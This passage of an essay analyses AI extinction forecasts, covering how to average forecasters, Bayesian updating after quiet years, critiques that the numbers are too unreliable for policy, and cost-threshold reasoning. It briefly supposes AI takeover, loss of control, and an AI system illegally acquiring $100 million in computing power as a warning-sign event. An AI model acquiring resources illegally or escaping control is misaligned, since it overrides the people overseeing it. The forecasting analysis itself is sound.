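| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Four AI models | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Hinton | – | About 10% |
| Hubinger | – | Over 10% |
| Turner | – | 33% |

The panels' extinction figures are rough because they come from dividing one group's median by another median and assuming that the ratio is the same in 2036 as in 2100. Even if they were three times too low, the gap between the superforecasters and Hubinger would still be about 60-fold. For comparison, Simpson's 0.2% a year, which is based only on the order of human births, comes to about 2% over the decade for extinction from any cause.

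A similar conversion doesn't work for the 2023 survey's 5% estimate, which has no deadline and covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Extinction by 2036 could account for anywhere from none to all of that 5%.

### Averaging forecasters

A reader who has no reason to prefer one forecaster may want to combine several. The simplest method is to average their overall probabilities for each date. With weights w that add up to 1:

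G(t) = w₁ × G₁(t) + w₂ × G₂(t) + …

Suppose Jonas has a 60% credence in a doom hypothesis and spreads the dates evenly over 20 years. Kira has a 20% credence and spreads them over 100 years. A tempting shortcut is to average their credences and their periods, which gives a 40% credence spread over 60 years. This gets the dates badly wrong:

| Years from now | Jonas | Kira | Average of the two forecasts | Forecast from averaged inputs |
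|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 60% | 4% | 32% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The shortcut fails because three quarters of the total risk comes from Jonas, and all of that risk comes early. Averaging two people's median dates has the same problem.

The weights have to change as quiet years pass. Jonas gave ten quiet years a 70% chance and Kira gave them a 98% chance, so after ten quiet years we multiply each person's weight by their figure and rescale the weights to total 100%. Each forecaster's own credence also falls in the usual way.

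| Quiet years | Weight on Jonas | Jonas's long-run risk | Kira's long-run risk | Combined long-run risk | Result if the weights stay equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 43% | 18% | 29% | 31% |
| 20 | 29% | 0% | 17% | 12% | 8% |

Keeping the weights equal gives too high a risk after ten years and too low a risk after 20. Treating the average as a single forecast and updating that is a quicker way to get the right answer. After 20 quiet years, the remaining risk is (40% − 32%)/(100% − 32%), or 12%.

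Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying n people's odds together and taking the nth root. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) had six answers to a question about AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Their simple average is 17%, but the group published 9.7%, the probability given by the geometric mean of the odds. People discussing the online essay *Dissolving AI risk* accepted that there are reasonable arguments for both methods.

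For dated forecasts, the geometric method can give different totals depending on how the time is divided. Jonas gives 30% to each of the first two decades and Kira gives 2% to each. The geometric method combines these into 8.6% per decade, which adds up to 17%, but it gives 20% when applied directly to their 20-year totals of 60% and 4%. The simple average gives 16% for each decade and 32% for the full 20 years, so its totals agree. A single answer of 0% also makes the geometric mean zero, and some of the researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0%.

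A curve through the median forecasts for different years may not match anyone's actual forecast, because the median for 2050 may come from one person and the median for 2100 from another. There is also no simple rule for updating such a curve. Choosing between the mean and the median can affect the result more than the data does. Anyone who thinks each researcher in the 2023 survey is equally likely to be right should use the mean of 16.2%, which is over three times the median.

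Averaging also assumes that each forecaster adds information the others don't. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers are close together, but Kauk thinks the models largely echo what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Counting the models as 241 extra forecasters would mean counting the same human opinions again.

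### What quiet years cannot show

It would help if the passing years could settle which forecaster is right. They can do so only to a limited extent. In the simplest case, the probability of no catastrophe by time t is 1 − p × F(t), so the credence and the timing distribution affect it only through their product. Different pairs with the same product fit a quiet period equally well:

| Credence at the start | Share of the timing distribution that has passed | Chance of the quiet period | Long-run risk afterwards |
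|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 92% | 78% |
| 40% | 20% | 92% | 35% |
| 20% | 40% | 92% | 13% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% | 2% |

Someone who holds the first view and someone who holds the last gave the quiet period the same probability. The Bayes factor between their views is therefore 1, so the quiet period doesn't favor either view over the other. Yet one of them now thinks doom is more likely than not, and the other thinks it has nearly been ruled out.

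Looking at the years one by one does not help. Suppose the person with 80% credence spreads the dates evenly over 100 years, and the person with 10% credence spreads them over 12.5 years. Both give catastrophe a 0.8% chance in each of the first twelve years, and they disagree only once the shorter window closes. A full century without catastrophe would have had a 20% chance on the first view and a 90% chance on the second, a Bayes factor of 4.5 in favor of the second. This is about as strong as the evidence from the hall light in the earlier flatmate example.

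Doctors have the same difficulty with cure models. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients have relapsed within five years of treatment. It may be that 80% of patients are uncured and relapse slowly, over 50 years, or that 10% are uncured and relapse within about six years. Both possibilities fit the five-year data equally well. After ten years, there would be 160 relapses in the first case and 100 in the second, an obvious difference with 1,000 patients. Doctors can therefore estimate the cured share only if they follow patients for longer than an uncured patient could plausibly take to relapse, and they need a medical reason to believe they have done so. Otherwise they may mistake a lull in relapses for a cure. Putter and Andersen made this mistake deliberately in their simulations.

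Forecasters of extinction are worse off in two ways. If they wait until the period covered by the timing distribution has passed, the forecast is no longer needed. They also have only one case to observe. In the medical example, a single patient had an 84% chance of still being well after ten years on the slow version and a 90% chance on the fast one, so finding that patient well barely favours either version.

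None of this makes the ordinary update wrong, but quiet years cannot tell a forecaster which combination of credence and timing to start with.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because P(doom) had become prominent in public debate and they thought the estimates were no more rigorous than before.

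Narayanan and Kapoor look for a way a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use past cases, counting accidents among similar drivers, but nothing resembles extinction from AI closely enough. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A reliable theory could replace past cases. Physics largely does so for asteroids, and Sherlock Holmes could calculate his chances of finding the pearl because he knew it was in one of six plaster busts. There is no comparable theory of AI takeover. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that their hunches about this are better than anyone else's.

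Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on democratic grounds. They do not want a state to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it should be able to explain why to the people this leaves worse off. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

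There is good evidence that the numbers are unreliable. When the institute surveyed people about human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% if they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million if they used the form "1 in X". The answer format alone changed the median by a factor of 750,000. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the 2023 survey, two descriptions of human-level AI produced median dates more than 69 years apart. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

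More data of the ordinary kind, such as a trend in deaths from AI so far, would not help much. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, such a trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones people are worried about.

Critics can overstate how far the forecasts disagree by ignoring deadlines. The Irish Times reports that the philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The article's examples include a 2023 forecast of a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200, compared with the superforecasters' 2.1% chance that one kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100. At a constant hazard, 30.5% by 2200 is about 15% by 2100, which reduces the gap from about fifteenfold to about sevenfold. That is still large, and it would be larger if both forecasts concerned the same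 death toll.

A government that rejects the numbers must still make a judgement about the risk. One reader of the original essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. A minister who does nothing has decided that the risk is too small to justify acting, whether or not the minister puts a percentage on it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others check who has been accurate, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and other methods.

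This reply is strong for questions with near deadlines but weaker for extinction, where no one can score the forecasts. AI forecasters have the same limitation. In July 2026, an AI model matched the superforecasters on the institute's test, but Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to find out how this performance declines as the questions become less ordinary.

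### Whether the answer depends on the description

A stronger argument, from 2026, is that even a perfect reasoner could not settle on a single probability of AI doom. It assumes a standard idealisation in which the reasoner gives more credence to theories that are simpler to state, halving a theory's starting weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. But the length of a description, and therefore the starting weight, depends on the language. The story in which AI kills everyone is short for someone whose basic concepts are about goals that go wrong, while someone who thinks in terms of institutions that adapt has a shorter description of the story in which people stay safe.

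Suppose the doom theory takes three fewer bits to state than the safety theory in the first language and three more in the second. A reasoner using the first language starts with odds of 8 to 1 on doom, a credence of 89%, and one using the second starts with odds of 1 to 8, or 11%. If both theories predict the same events up to now, the evidence has a Bayes factor of 1 and neither reasoner's credence changes. An asteroid is the argument's contrasting case, because measuring its orbit would soon bring everyone to about the same answer.

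The same evidence may even push people's views further apart. If a new AI model finds thousands of security flaws, one camp may see a dangerous ability and the other a chance to fix the flaws. Definitions of doom that include the permanent loss of humanity's potential are also hard to test, because no finite record can show that humanity will never recover. Extinction largely avoids this problem.

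The argument depends on the evidence being nearly neutral. The calculation for quiet years supports that assumption, since very different views can fit the same years. The assumption is less convincing for other evidence, such as tests of whether AI systems obey their developers. If the two reasoners agree that a test result is 64 times as likely when AI is safe, their odds on doom become 1 to 8 and 1 to 512, or credences of 11% and 0.2%. Both now consider doom unlikely, though their credences still differ.

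The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI looked together for near-term questions that would change their minds. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They expected the answer to one of their best questions, due in 2030, to close only about 5% of that gap on average. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen later, so even a well-chosen test may not change either side's forecast much.

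### Scoring nearer events and acting on a range

Even those who reject the rest of the 2026 argument can use its closing suggestion that rival camps agree in advance on an event that would come before the catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. One such event would be an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power. Similarly, Harford likes the institute's AI forecasts because they include smaller losses of money and life that people can observe.

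The institute's panel has already made one forecast in this two-part form. Panelists estimated the probability that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and then when the event would happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 62%, with a 50% chance that the event, if it happens, comes before 2035. Multiplying these gives about a 31% chance of such an event before 2035. The superforecasters said 70% and gave the same timing, which makes it 35%.

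If 2035 passes without such an event, the experts' figure for 2050 should fall from 62% to (62% − 31%)/(100% − 31%), or 45%, and the superforecasters' from 70% to 54%. If an event does happen, it will support both groups' forecasts over the public's median of 35%. It would still be indirect evidence about extinction, because someone can expect many accidents without expecting doom.

It matters exactly how a forecast defines its event. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models were already public, but a vaguer question would have left the forecasters arguing over who was right.

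Until such results are available, it is more honest to give a range than a single figure. The converted forecasts for extinction from AI by 2036 run from about 0.06% to 33%. A range this wide can still guide a decision, because the decision often depends only on whether the risk is above some threshold.

Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction over the next decade. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, it would save 480,000 lives on average if the risk is 0.06%, and 80 million if the risk is 10%. If a government is willing to spend $1 million to save a life, a $100 billion measure is worthwhile whenever the ten-year risk is above 0.0125%. Every forecast in the range is above that threshold, so the forecasters could support the measure without agreeing on the size of the risk.

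They would also have to agree that the measure works. If it pushed development towards less careful companies, it could be a mistake at any level of risk. The dispute would also matter again if the measure cost more. At $20 trillion, the threshold is 2.5%, so the measure would be justified by Hubinger's figure but not by the panels' figures.
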